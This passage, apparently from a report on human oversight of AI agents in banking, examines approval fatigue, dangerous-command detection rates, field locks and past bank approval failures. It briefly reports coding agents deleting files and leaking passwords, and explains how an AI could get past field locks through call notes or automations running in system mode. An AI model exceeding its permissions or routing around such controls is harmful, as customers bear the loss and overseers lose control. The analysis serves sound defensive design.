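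Bankers seem to recognise both the bias and the pressure. Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software to banks, surveyed 230 US banking professionals in April 2026 for its *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026). It asked which human factor posed the greatest risk to their AI safety framework. Automation bias came first (34%), followed by misaligned incentives (27%), a skills gap (21%) and employees' use of unapproved AI (17%). Respondents chose from these four answers, so the survey shows how they rank the risks, not how often reviewers actually approve mistakes.

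The top two answers are hard to separate in practice. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, told American Banker that employees rewarded for speed will probably defer to the AI and say its work looks good. A bank that counts the proposals each employee clears per hour, but not the mistakes they catch, encourages 30-second reviews.

### What programmers do with approval prompts

The best data on people approving an AI agent's actions comes from programming. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it asks permission before it acts, which can mean dozens or hundreds of prompts a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and describes *approval fatigue*, in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026 the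 figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate does not prove that users are rubber-stamping. If 98% of proposals are correct, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of them. Anthropic accepts that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A plan is easier to disagree with than a command because it describes what the AI intends to do, and users usually have an opinion about that. Plans may also be wrong more often.

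Anthropic's experiment is more revealing because it included a command that everyone should have rejected. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. About 17% blocked it when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% did when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

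The drop from 17% to 5% in testers who caught the dangerous command fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main explanation, because about five in six testers missed the command even early on. The experiment also can't separate fatigue from the rarity of dangerous commands, because each tester saw only one, and a tester who had answered 50 prompts had seen 50 ordinary commands in a row. Those who got through 50 prompts may also have already been the fastest clickers.

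Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most of the prompts with an automated check, so it had a commercial interest in showing that people review badly. The testers also had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. Even so, 13.6% is very low for a command that Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous.

Many users stop reviewing individual actions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. Anthropic notes, in text reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that some of this increase may only reflect people changing a default setting they never liked.

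Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. That is a move from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop. It works for a programmer who is watching the agent and can undo what it did, but less well for a bank's emails.

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of AI coding agents misusing files, for example by deleting them or leaking passwords. The user's review contributed to the problem in 105 of these. In 80 reports, the agent's action was approved automatically, in many cases because the user had turned on "YOLO mode", which allows everything. In 31, the approval prompt did not give the user enough information to decide. Some reports fall into both groups.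 People rarely write a public report about a prompt that worked, so the study can't show how much damage the prompts prevented.

### Screens that leave out the evidence

In the 31 cases with uninformative prompts, a more attentive user might have done no better. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a prompt asking to run a program called "setup.py". The request looks routine, but the program could do almost anything, and the prompt doesn't show its contents, so the user has to guess what it will do.

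The dispute ticket from the phone call has the same flaw. The screen shows the category "general enquiry" but not which team will receive the ticket. A reviewer who doesn't know how the bank routes its tickets could look at the screen for three minutes and still approve the ticket.

Showing reviewers more information can make a wrong proposal more convincing. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians systematically biased AI recommendations. The clinicians' diagnoses became less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not eliminate the harm.

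In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, then could change their answers after seeing an AI's answer with citations. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But some physicians who had been right switched to the AI's wrong answer. They kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the citations supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one seemed to. These numbers are small, and the physicians judged the citations themselves, so the AI's more persuasive mistakes may simply have been harder to spot.

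A bank could easily run into the same problem with the customer's address. Suppose the transcription software misheard 418 as 481. A careful reviewer clicks the link beside the proposal, sees 481 in the transcript and approves. Checking the transcript has made him more confident in the wrong number. He could have caught the error only by listening to the recording.

Information that tells people where to look seems more useful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians evaluated six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence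 interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two cues together, so it can't show which one helped. The traffic light seems more likely, because it could direct physicians' attention to the bad recommendations. The employee who could make only 36 careful checks had no such guidance.

### How far the programming evidence applies to bank staff

A programmer usually reviews his own agent's actions on his own computer, interrupting work he would rather be doing, and he can often turn off the approval prompts. For a bank employee, reviewing may be part of the job. He may be unable to change the settings, and he knows that an auditor could ask about his decisions. He also reads addresses and emails, which are much easier to understand than computer commands. These differences should make him more careful than the programmer.

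A bank employee gets less feedback on his approvals than a programmer does. Zhong and colleagues studied reports of damage, and in 83% of those that make clear whether the user noticed it, the user noticed at once. A bank employee who approves the wrong house number may never hear about it, because the replacement card goes astray a month later and a different colleague takes the complaint. The programmer also has his own files at stake, while at the bank the customer is the one left waiting for a card.

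A bank should therefore not assume that its staff will catch 13.6% of bad proposals, or 5% late in the afternoon. But it can expect the same general pattern wherever staff receive many requests, almost all of them harmless, and can clear each one in a second with a button. The move to automatic approval can also happen in a bank. An employee who can't switch off the review can ask his manager to do it, and the manager can cite months of logged approvals as evidence that the AI is reliable.

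### When reviewers reject good advice

Reviewers also override an AI that is right, as the lenders did. The physicians in the citation experiment did too, to a lesser degree. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was correct, they switched to the AI's answer only 64% of the time. An earlier trial, from 2024, gave half of 50 physicians access to a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the physicians with access scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so those with access evidently left much of its help unused.

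Hiring experiments have had mixed results on whether people follow an AI's recommendations. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants received recommendations from a simulated AI and chose three of five candidates to interview. Their choices reflected the AI's racial bias, whereas participants in the JRC's experiment mostly relied on their own judgment.

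The JRC experiment suggests that reviewers' preferences affect what they override. Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants overrode the fair AI in favour of candidates who matched their own preferences. In interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. If bank staff think the same way, they may catch the promised refund, which would cost the bank money, more readily than the misfiled dispute, which leaves the customer with the loss.

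A suspicious reviewer can also do harm. Of the 300 proposals in the daily queue, 294 are correct. If he catches three of the six mistakes but wrongly changes 1% of the correct ones, he adds about three new mistakes, and the bank's records are no more accurate than if he had approved everything.

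## What harm can a wrong update, message or ticket do, and do locked fields prevent it?

Three missed mistakes in a day may do no harm, or they may let a stranger get a customer's bank card. The harm depends on which mistakes they were and how long they go unnoticed.

Many managers think of customer records as low-risk. Gillespie (2026), in *45% of execs limit human AI oversight to high-stakes work*, reports a survey of 518 US executives for Zapier, which sells approval software. Of those executives, 79% would accept an AI updating a customer record without telling them first, compared with 60% for approving a budget item under $1,000. About half (52%) said their companies base human approval on whether an action can be undone. A record update looks safe by that test because an employee can retype a field in seconds. In many businesses a wrong address only misdirects a brochure, but a bank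 posts cards to the address on record.

### The wrong house number

Once someone notices the mistake, any employee who is allowed to edit addresses and knows the right number can correct it. Salesforce's *Headless Doesn't Mean Ungoverned*, a guide to letting outside AI agents use its customer-record software, recommends tracking field history on every type of record an agent can modify, partly so that changes can be rolled back. In this case, a rollback would restore the customer's old address, which is also wrong. The bank can get the right address only from the recording of the call or from the customer.

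Mail already sent to 481 is harder to put right. If a stranger there has read the customer's bank statement, the bank can't undo that. It can cancel a card sent there and issue another, but the customer has to wait for it.

The US federal regulation *Identity Theft Red Flags* (eCFR) applies to national banks and federal savings associations that issue debit or credit cards. If a bank receives a change of address and then, within a short period (at least 30 days), a request for an additional or replacement card on the same account, it may not issue the card until it has assessed whether the address change is valid.

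The bank can do this by notifying the customer at her former address, or by another means they have already agreed on, and giving her a reasonable way to promptly report a wrong change. It can also use another method from its own identity-theft procedures. According to *Interagency Examination Procedures*, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the federal banking agencies and the Federal Trade Commission to write such rules for card issuers, so the duty extends beyond national banks.

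The rule could easily apply to the phone call, because the customer has reported a payment she didn't authorise and may well ask for a new card before she hangs up. But the rule is designed for identity theft, where a thief changes a victim's address and then orders a card to it. Suppose the bank texts her that it has received a card request after a change of address, and asks her to call if she didn't make the change. She did move and ask for a card, so she ignores the text. The regulation doesn't require the notice to show the new address. If the text included the number 481, she would have a real chance of spotting the mistake.

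The bank may instead validate the address when it first hears of the change, and then it needn't do so again when the card request arrives. If its procedures rely on the caller passing security questions, they confirm her identity but don't reveal that the bank recorded 481 when she said 418. Salesforce's *Best Practices for Secure Agentforce Implementation* classes updating account details as a "private action", which an agent should perform only after confirming the person's identity. That check is meant to keep out impostors and wouldn't catch a misheard number either.

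The rule doesn't cover statements or letters. It also applies only when someone requests a card, so it seems not to cover automatic replacements for expiring cards. If the bank uses the minimum period of 30 days, it can send a card requested on day 31 to 481 without this check.

### The dispute in the wrong queue

The misfiled ticket causes harm by creating delay. Regulation E, the US rule on electronic payments to and from consumers' accounts, sets deadlines for investigating payments that customers report as unauthorised. A phone call is enough to start those deadlines running, according to *Procedures for resolving errors*, which the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes with official commentary. The bank may ask the customer to confirm the report in writing, but it can't wait for that confirmation before investigating.

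The dates below assume that she called on Monday 3 August 2026 and that the bank's business days are Monday to Friday.

| Time limit | What the bank must do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Promptly | Begin investigating | From 3 August |
| 10 business days after the call | Decide whether there was an error, or give her a provisional credit and take longer | 17 August |
| 2 business days after a provisional credit | Tell her its amount and date | 19 August at the latest |
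| 45 days after the call | Finish a longer investigation | 17 September |
| 90 days after the call | Finish it, if the payment was a point-of-sale debit-card transaction or began abroad, or if the account was new | 1 November |
| 1 business day after finding an error | Correct it | Depends on the finding |
| 3 business days after finishing | Report the results to her | Depends on the finish |

For a payment within 30 days of the first deposit to an account, the bank has 20 business days instead of 10.

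The customer's $240 went out by debit card, so the bank may well have 90 days to finish. The 17 August deadline matters more to her because by then she should have either an answer or the use of her money. The bank may hold back up to $50 of the provisional credit in some circumstances, leaving her at least $190. It can withhold the whole credit if it required written confirmation and didn't receive it within 10 business days, but it has to tell her about that requirement when she calls. The employee in the example told her only that the bank would look into the payment.

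"General enquiry" is a plausible category because Regulation E similarly distinguishes questions from reports of errors. The deadlines don't apply when a customer only asks whether a payment has left her account, because she hasn't reported an error, but they do apply if she says she didn't authorise it. A reviewer who reads "customer asked about a $240 payment" in the ticket can't tell which happened.

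Anyone who recognises the ticket as a dispute can move it to the right team in seconds. If that happens on 5 August, the customer loses very little. If the general enquiries team first opens the ticket on 20 August, the bank has already missed the deadline for the provisional credit. The bank can still return her money the same day, since the commentary allows a final correction without an investigation. That may be its best option anyway, because the bank bears the burden of proving that the customer authorised the payment, as Benton (2025) explains in *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E*.

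Federal Reserve examiners find violations like this. In *Error Resolution Under Regulation E*, Sonbuchner (2025) describes banks that start investigations late or fail to give provisional credit on time. He recommends checking that disputes reach the right people whether they arrive through a teller, a receptionist or an email inbox. He also suggests searching the bank's log of disputes for long investigations in which the customer received no credit. That search would probably miss the $240 dispute, because a dispute filed as a general enquiry may never enter the log.

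### The refund nobody offered

After reading the email, the customer may spend the refund she expects or stop asking about the fee. An employee can send a correction within the hour, but the bank will then have broken a written promise to someone who has just reported a possible fraud. The easiest fix is often for an employee with authority over fees to pay the refund.

Whether such an email legally binds the bank depends on the facts and on state law. Regulation E provides a clearer example. Once a bank tells a customer that a provisional credit has become final, Sonbuchner says, it generally can't reverse the credit, even if it later learns that she authorised the payment or that the merchant has already refunded her. His example is a bank that had finished its investigation, so an email sent by mistake on the first day might be treated differently. Still, a reviewer in a hurry could miss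 the one-word difference between "we have provisionally credited $240" and "we have credited $240".

In this case the bank may owe the refund. The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.11 Procedures for Resolving Errors* says that when a bank corrects an error, it must also refund any fees it charged because of the error, but not fees it would have charged anyway. If the unauthorised $240 pushed the account into overdraft, the customer should get the overdraft fee back. Sonbuchner reports that some banks don't refund such fees when they correct errors.

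So the email's promise is premature, but a reviewer who replaces it with "the fee was correct" may make a worse mistake. An accurate email would say that the bank will refund the fee if it finds that an unauthorised payment caused it. To write that, the reviewer has to connect the fee with the dispute, but the AI has put them in separate proposals. If the dispute also goes to the wrong team, perhaps nobody will connect them.

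Other wrong emails would look like ordinary customer service. An AI might ask the customer to contact the merchant, file a police report or visit a branch before the bank investigates. Sonbuchner lists all three among the conditions that a bank may not impose before it starts an investigation.

### How a field lock works

A *field lock* prevents the AI from changing certain fields of a record while leaving others editable. In Microsoft's customer-record system, for example, an administrator turns on security for a column (a field that every record of a given type has) and then chooses which users or teams can access it. Microsoft's *Column-level security to control access* says the restriction applies to all requests for data, including those from other programs. An AI therefore can't get around it by avoiding the usual screen.

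Microsoft has separate permissions for filling in a column when creating a record and for changing it later. A bank could let the AI choose a ticket's category when it opens the ticket but not change it afterwards, so the AI couldn't overwrite an employee's correction. The lock wouldn't have helped with the $240 dispute, because the AI chose the wrong category when it opened the ticket.

Microsoft stores an address in separate columns for each line, the city and so on, and warns that an administrator has to secure all the relevant ones. If a bank locked only the city, the AI couldn't change the customer's city to Chicago, but it could still change her street number to 481.

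A lock is much more reliable than an instruction. If a bank tells its AI never to change an address, the AI will probably comply, but it may misunderstand an unusual request or follow a conflicting instruction. With a lock, other software blocks the change. Salesforce cites this difference as a reason not to rely on an outside agent's own guardrails, because a company that gives the agent access may not know who built it or what those guardrails allow.

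The lock has to apply to the account that makes the change. When an outside agent connects to Salesforce, it acts as the employee who logged in and can change whatever that employee can change. Salesforce also offers a separate layer of control over the agent's individual requests. A bank that builds its own approval step should check which account makes the changes, because a lock on the AI's account has no effect if the software carries out approved proposals under the reviewer's account.

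### Listing what the AI may change, or what it may not

A bank can list the fields the AI may change and lock the rest, or list the fields it may not change and leave the rest open. In a customer record with 200 fields, the AI can change 196 if the bank forbids four, but only six if the bank permits six.

If the bank lists only the fields the AI may not change, the AI can change any field added later, such as one for a relative who may act on the customer's behalf, until somebody remembers to add it to the list. A list of permitted fields blocks changes to new fields by default. If the bank accidentally leaves a field off the permitted list, the AI fails at some task and an employee complains, but an omission from the forbidden list can go unnoticed because everything appears to work.

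Salesforce recommends that companies list what an agent needs to do, work out the minimum access for those actions and grant only that. It warns against reusing a customer service representative's permissions, because the agent would also get access to sales, billing and internal notes that it doesn't need. New agents on Salesforce's own platform, Agentforce, have no permissions by default. In Microsoft's column security, by contrast, an ordinary column follows the permissions for the whole table until an administrator secures it. After that, each user needs specific access to the column.

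A list of permissions takes longer to write, so a bank in a hurry may prefer to lock the few fields that everyone agrees are dangerous.

### What four locks leave open

Suppose a bank locks four of the ten fields below. The last three columns show whether a wrong entry by the AI could still contribute to each kind of harm from the phone call. The choice of fields is illustrative.

| Field | Locked? | Mail, cards or notices go astray | Customer gets a false promise | Dispute misses a deadline |
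|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postal address | Yes | – | – | – |
| Social Security number | Yes | – | – | – |
| Card status | Yes | – | – | – |
| Fee refund amount | Yes | – | – | – |
| Email address | No | Yes | No | No |
| Contact preference | No | Yes | No | No |
| Call notes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ticket category | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ticket status | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attachments | No | Yes | Yes | No |

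The locks stop only one of the three original mistakes, the address change. The AI can still file the dispute as a general enquiry. It can also promise the refund, since an email is not a field in the record. The lock on the refund amount makes that promise less likely to be kept, because the AI can't enter the refund.

*Call notes* can contribute to all three harms, and a bank can hardly lock them if it bought the AI to write them. If the address field is locked, the AI might still write "customer has moved to 481, please update" in the notes. An employee then copies 481 into the field, so the number comes from the AI even though the lock worked as intended and a person entered the address.

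Notes also reach people who never heard the call. ServiceNow's case-management software can use AI to summarise a card dispute from the fields in the case record. An employee can post the summary to the case's work notes, according to ServiceNow's *Exploring Now Assist for Financial Services Operations (FSO)*. If one field wrongly shows that the customer recognised the payment, the summary may repeat the error, and the next employee could mistake the note for a colleague's own finding.

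Contact preferences and email addresses determine who receives the bank's warnings, so changing them is riskier than it looks. If the AI switches the customer from email to paper, her statements may start going to the house she has just left. If it enters the wrong email address, the bank could send the notice about her replacement card to a stranger.

*Category and status fields* often start automatic steps. Closing a ticket might send the customer a message that her problem is resolved, or stop the reminders about a deadline. These steps can also change fields that the AI can't change itself. According to Salesforce's *Security Considerations for Flow Design*, automations that start when a record changes run in "system mode", which doesn't enforce field permissions. This is often useful because an automation may have to do things that the person who triggered it isn't allowed to do, but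 it also means that an AI could set an open status field to "fee waived" and trigger an automation that fills in the locked refund amount.

Salesforce advises companies to limit what these automations do. Custom programs need checking as well. According to Salesforce's *Set an Access Mode for Database Operations*, they enforce the current user's field permissions by default only in version 67.0 and later of the programming interface. In earlier versions, the programmer has to turn this on. If a bank locks a field, an older program could therefore still change it on the AI's behalf.

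Microsoft's column security can't lock some of these fields, including a record's status, its owner and a person's name. To stop an AI from closing disputes, a bank using that system would need another control, such as removing the AI's permission to edit tickets at all.

Attachments can do harm because people trust documents. An AI that attaches the wrong fee letter to an email makes a promise that the email's text doesn't contain. If the letter belongs to another customer, it also discloses that customer's dealings with the bank. A reviewer who reads only the email's text will miss both problems.

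Edits that look harmless individually can also be dangerous together. Suppose the AI gets one digit of a customer's mobile number wrong on Monday, then changes her contact preference from email to text on Tuesday. Both edits look routine, and different reviewers approve them. On Wednesday, someone orders a replacement card in her name, and the bank texts its warning to a stranger. Locking her postal address would not prevent this, because neither edit changes it.

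### Do locks make reviewers less careful with the rest?

A reviewer who knows that the bank has locked the dangerous fields may assume that the open ones are safe. No published study seems to have tested this directly. The nearest evidence is that people miss a larger share of mistakes when mistakes are rare. Locks keep some of the AI's mistakes out of the queue, so the reviewer sees fewer mistakes and may miss a larger share of them. But he also has fewer fields to check, so he may check them better.

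Reviewers' detection rate would have to fall a lot to cancel out the benefit of a good set of locks. Suppose the AI attempts 100 wrong changes, and reviewers catch half and let 50 through. If locked fields block 40 of the 100, reviewers see only the other 60. Their detection rate would have to fall from 50% to below 17% before more than 50 got through.

If the locked fields account for only 10 of the 100 wrong changes, reviewers see 90, and a fall in the detection rate to 44% would cancel the gain. In general, where *L* is the share of wrong changes in locked fields and *d* is the detection rate without locks, the bank has fewer errors with locks as long as the new detection rate stays above:

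Break-even detection rate = 1 − (1 − d) / (1 − L)

This calculation treats every error as equally harmful. A bank presumably locks the fields where errors do the most harm, so the locks may be worth having even if the total number of errors rises slightly. The calculation also leaves out errors made when someone copies the AI's wrong value into a locked field by hand.

The greater danger may be that locked fields lead managers to weaken review. A bank that has locked four fields can describe its AI as restricted and its customer data as protected, then allow only 30 seconds per review or let unreviewed proposals take effect overnight. Either decision exposes customers to mistakes in the six open fields.

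### The case for locks

A field lock doesn't depend on the reviewer's attention. If it applies to the account that makes the change, it stops the AI from changing the postal address even if a tired reviewer clicks "Accept all" or a timeout rule executes a proposal nobody has opened.

Locks are also easier to test than reviewers. An administrator can log in with the AI's permissions, try to change the address and see whether the software refuses. They should then change each open field and check whether any locked field changes too, which would reveal an automation running in system mode. They'll have to repeat the test whenever someone adds a field or an automation.

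The main drawback of a lock is that it stops correct changes along with wrong ones. If 40 customers report a new address in a day and an employee spends two minutes entering each, the lock adds 80 minutes of staff work. But an employee who types the address during the call can read it back, and the customer can correct a wrong house number.

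## Why have two or three approvers still missed large errors at banks?

A bank that doesn't trust one reviewer to stay alert can add a second or a third. Banks did this for large payments long before they had AI agents. Some of the errors that reviewers missed ended up in court or with a regulator, which left detailed records. None of the four cases below involved an AI model.

The cases can't show how often approval fails. When a second approver catches a mistake, nobody sues and the public never hears of it.

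### Revlon: three approvers and one field

Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. On 11 August 2020 it meant to send the lenders only interest, but it also sent them about $894 million of its own money, repaying the whole outstanding loan three years early.

The Second Circuit's appeals ruling in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022) describes how this happened. A few lenders were exchanging their part of the loan for a new one, and Revlon had decided to pay every lender the interest due to date. The easiest way to do this in Citibank's loan software, and perhaps the only way, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. By default, the software would then wire the principal out of the bank. To keep the money inside, the employee had to override the default and direct the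 principal to an internal "wash account".

To override it, the employee had to enter the wash account in three fields, called "front", "fund" and "principal". He filled in only "principal".

Citibank required three people to approve a payment like this one. An employee of Wipro, an Indian contractor, entered it, and his team manager, who had told him to start, checked it. A senior Citibank manager in Delaware gave the final approval. All three believed that filling in the "principal" field was enough, so the screen looked correct to them. The software warned that money would leave the bank, but some money was supposed to leave, and the warning gave no amount.

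The approvers could have caught the mistake by looking up the three fields in the software's manual, or by comparing the outgoing total with the amount Revlon had sent that afternoon, which covered only the interest.

Nothing stopped the payment, and Citibank discovered the mistake the next day and asked for the principal back. Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, according to the law firm Choate (2022), but others kept more than $500 million. Those who kept the money had a strong reason to hold on to a full repayment, because Revlon seemed deeply insolvent and its debt was trading at 20% to 30% of face value.

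In February 2021 a federal trial court ruled that the lenders could keep the money, under a New York rule that sometimes protects creditors who receive a mistaken payment of a debt. The Second Circuit overturned that judgment in September 2022, because the lenders had notice of the mistake and the loan wasn't yet due. Getting that decision took Citibank two years, and the appeals court still sent the case back to the trial court.

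### $81 trillion in place of $280

Two months after the Revlon payment, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2020), which supervises national banks in the United States, fined Citibank $400 million for long-standing failures in risk management and internal controls. In July 2024, the OCC (2024) fined it another $75 million for fixing them too slowly. Between the two fines, in April 2024, Citigroup mistakenly credited a client's account with $81 trillion because of an input error. The error became public ten months later, when Gandel and Franklin (2025) reported it in the *Financial Times* article *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in 'near miss'*.

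Citigroup's sanctions screening had blocked four payments, totaling $280, to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. The bank quickly cleared them, but they remained stuck in its system. The technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a back-up screen that staff rarely used. The amount field was pre-filled with 15 zeros, which the employee was supposed to delete but didn't. A second official checked the transaction and missed the mistake.

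Citigroup therefore credited the customer with $81 trillion, about 289 billion times the right amount and far more than the bank's total assets. Gandel and Franklin don't say what the second official saw or how long he looked. Perhaps he thought the zeros were part of the screen. He could have caught the mistake just by comparing the credit with the original payments, which came to $280.

Ninety minutes after the credit posted, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. Citigroup reversed the credit several hours later, and no money left the bank. The second official had been checking a form, while the third employee was looking at the balances, where an extra $81 trillion is hard to overlook. He probably caught the error for that reason, not because he was more careful.

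Citigroup says its controls would also have stopped the money from leaving. That is plausible, and it makes this a much less serious failure than Revlon. But according to an internal report seen by the *Financial Times*, Citigroup had ten near misses of $1 billion or more that year and 13 the year before. Several former regulators and bank risk managers told the newspaper that near misses of that size were unusual in American banking.

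### 711 warnings

Citigroup's London trading company had no second approver for the order that went wrong on 2 May 2022. It relied on automatic warnings, most of which the trader could override, and on other teams that watched orders as they went to market.

The trader meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of a share index instead of the field for the order's value. One unit cost more than $7,600, so the software built an order worth $444 billion.

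The trader did check the value before continuing, but a price feed was down and the software had substituted −1 for the missing price. The field the trader looked at multiplied 58 million units by −1 and showed −58,000,000, which looked right to someone expecting 58 million. Other fields on the same screen showed the real total.

A pop-up then showed 711 warnings, 18 at a time, so reading them all meant going through 40 screens. The buttons were "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all". The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, counts 65 of the 711 as hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The trader overrode the other 646 without scrolling down. One of those 646 concerned the total size of the basket, but it gave no figure because of the missing price.

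A final box then gave the value of the remaining orders correctly, as about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK".

| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader created them | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks cancelled them | 58 | $248bn |
| Trading system rejected them, for missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7bn |
| Trading system suspended them after they began to execute | 242 | $163bn |
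| Still running when the trader cancelled everything | 42 | $24.6bn |

The trader's two confirmations stopped none of the $444 billion, most of which was blocked by automatic limits. The last box showed $196 billion, and the trader would have had to compare that with $58 million to catch the error. By then the trader had already checked the value once and thought it was right.

The staff monitoring orders didn't stop it either. The team that normally monitored such orders was on leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes earlier. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and escalated none of them. While European share prices fell, its staff phoned other trading desks and read the news to find out why. A separate monitoring team saw only eight of 234 alerts about suspended orders, because its system had filtered out the rest. That team sent an email 20 minutes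 after the trader had cancelled the order.

The trader found the mistake by opening a different system, which showed the desk's overall exposure to the market. It showed a fast-growing bet of $800 million against shares, when it should have shown a position of about $1.1 billion that gained if shares rose. The trader cancelled the order 14 minutes after entering it, but Citigroup had already sold $1.4 billion of shares and lost $48 million as a result.

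In May 2024 the FCA fined the company £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33,880,000, about £61.6 million in total. Both fines included a 30% discount for settling. The FCA criticised the pop-up but treated the lack of a hard block on a basket's total value as the main failing. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a block since 2013. London added one, set at $4 billion, 11 days after the incident.

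### Six hundred signatures a day

The 2010 foreclosure scandal resembles human review of AI actions more closely than the other cases, because it involved a long queue of routine documents, most of them probably correct.

In many American states, a lender has to go to court to take the house of a borrower who has stopped paying. Each affidavit in these cases needed two people. An employee swore that the lender held the mortgage and that the borrower was behind, and a notary witnessed the signature and confirmed that the employee had really sworn to those facts. Judges usually decided the cases on the documents alone.

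At Wells Fargo, signers and notaries both approved foreclosure documents without doing the checks they were supposed to do. The US housing department's inspector general interviewed 22 signers and 11 notaries for its *Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012). Some signers had signed up to 600 documents a day, and most checked only that their own name was typed correctly. Notaries stamped up to 1,000 a day without seeing anyone sign, and some stamped documents that had not yet been signed. This practice became known as *robo-signing*.

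Signers told senior managers that they couldn't handle the workload. In March 2008 the bank cut the time for processing an affidavit from 5–7 days to 1–2. Signers were encouraged by email to set aside 30 minutes a day for the job, but they often had more than 100 affidavits to sign in a morning, which would leave less than 18 seconds for each.

One manager and her staff began reading and verifying every affidavit before signing. She planned to do this for two weeks to find out how many people the work required. Within days the backlog was so large that senior managers noticed and ordered her to stop.

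The signers saw finished documents that others had prepared. *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (Maine District Court, 2010) describes how this worked at another company, GMAC Mortgage. Stephan led a team of 14 people who printed the documents, filled in the blanks and stamped the names, and he was the only one on the team who could sign. He had three days of training for the role, with no written materials. When a borrower's lawyer showed him an affidavit he had signed, he couldn't remember signing it.

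Once a signer had signed the affidavit, the foreclosure went ahead by default. To check it properly, the signer would have had to open the loan records and compare the debt, the fees and the borrower's recent payments with the affidavit. The *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (Federal Reserve, OCC and OTS, 2011) covered 14 mortgage companies and found that they lacked adequate records of how the figures in the affidavits related to their own books. It also found weak quality control at all 14.

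Most of the unread affidavits may still have been right on the main point. Regulators reviewed about 2,800 files and found that the borrowers were seriously behind on their loans. Only a limited number of foreclosures should not have gone ahead, for example because the borrower was keeping up payments under a trial agreement. The GAO, the audit office of Congress, also reports that regulators did not find widespread cases of this kind, though the sample was too small to estimate how many there were nationally. If nearly every affidavit was correct, that would help explain why the practice lasted so long, because a signer could go for months without hearing of a mistake. Meanwhile, nobody was checking on behalf of borrowers who had valid trial agreements.

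Outsiders stopped the signing of unread affidavits. Stephan testified that he didn't read the affidavits he signed, and the Maine court dismissed the foreclosure in which he was questioned, according to Justia's *Federal Nat'l Mortgage Ass'n v. Bradbury*. The court also ordered Fannie Mae, which had brought the case, to pay the borrower's legal costs of exposing the affidavit. In October 2010 Bank of America halted its court foreclosures for a review. The bank announced that it had found no problems but would resubmit 102,000 affidavits, according to a separate HUD OIG memorandum on the bank (2012).

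In February 2012 the federal government and 49 state attorneys general reached a $25 billion settlement with the five largest mortgage companies, including Wells Fargo and Bank of America. HUD's *Federal Government and State Attorneys General Reach $25 Billion Agreement* (2012) lists robo-signed affidavits, deceptive practices in changing the terms of loans, and other abuses among the violations, so the $25 billion covers more than robo-signing. The companies also had to accept new foreclosure standards and an independent monitor.

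### Why three reviewers are not three times as safe

People usually argue for more approvers by multiplying their miss rates. If each approver independently misses 30% of errors, 9% get past two approvers and 2.7% get past three. At that rate, about one error in 37 would get past Citibank's three approvers.

The calculation works only if the second reviewer is as likely to catch an error the first one missed as any other error. That wasn't true in the Revlon case, because all three approvers had the same wrong belief about one field. A fourth or fifth colleague with that belief would have approved the payment too.

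A simple model shows how quickly the benefit of extra reviewers disappears. Let *d* be each reviewer's detection rate, *n* the number of reviewers and *h* the share of errors that none of them can recognise, because their screen doesn't show the evidence or because they all misunderstand it in the same way. The reviewers check for the other errors independently.

Share of errors missed = h + (1 − h) · (1 − d / (1 − h))ⁿ

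In the table, every reviewer working alone catches 70% of all errors. Only the size of the shared blind spot changes.

| Errors nobody can recognise (*h*) | Missed by one reviewer | Missed by two | Missed by three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 9% | 2.7% |
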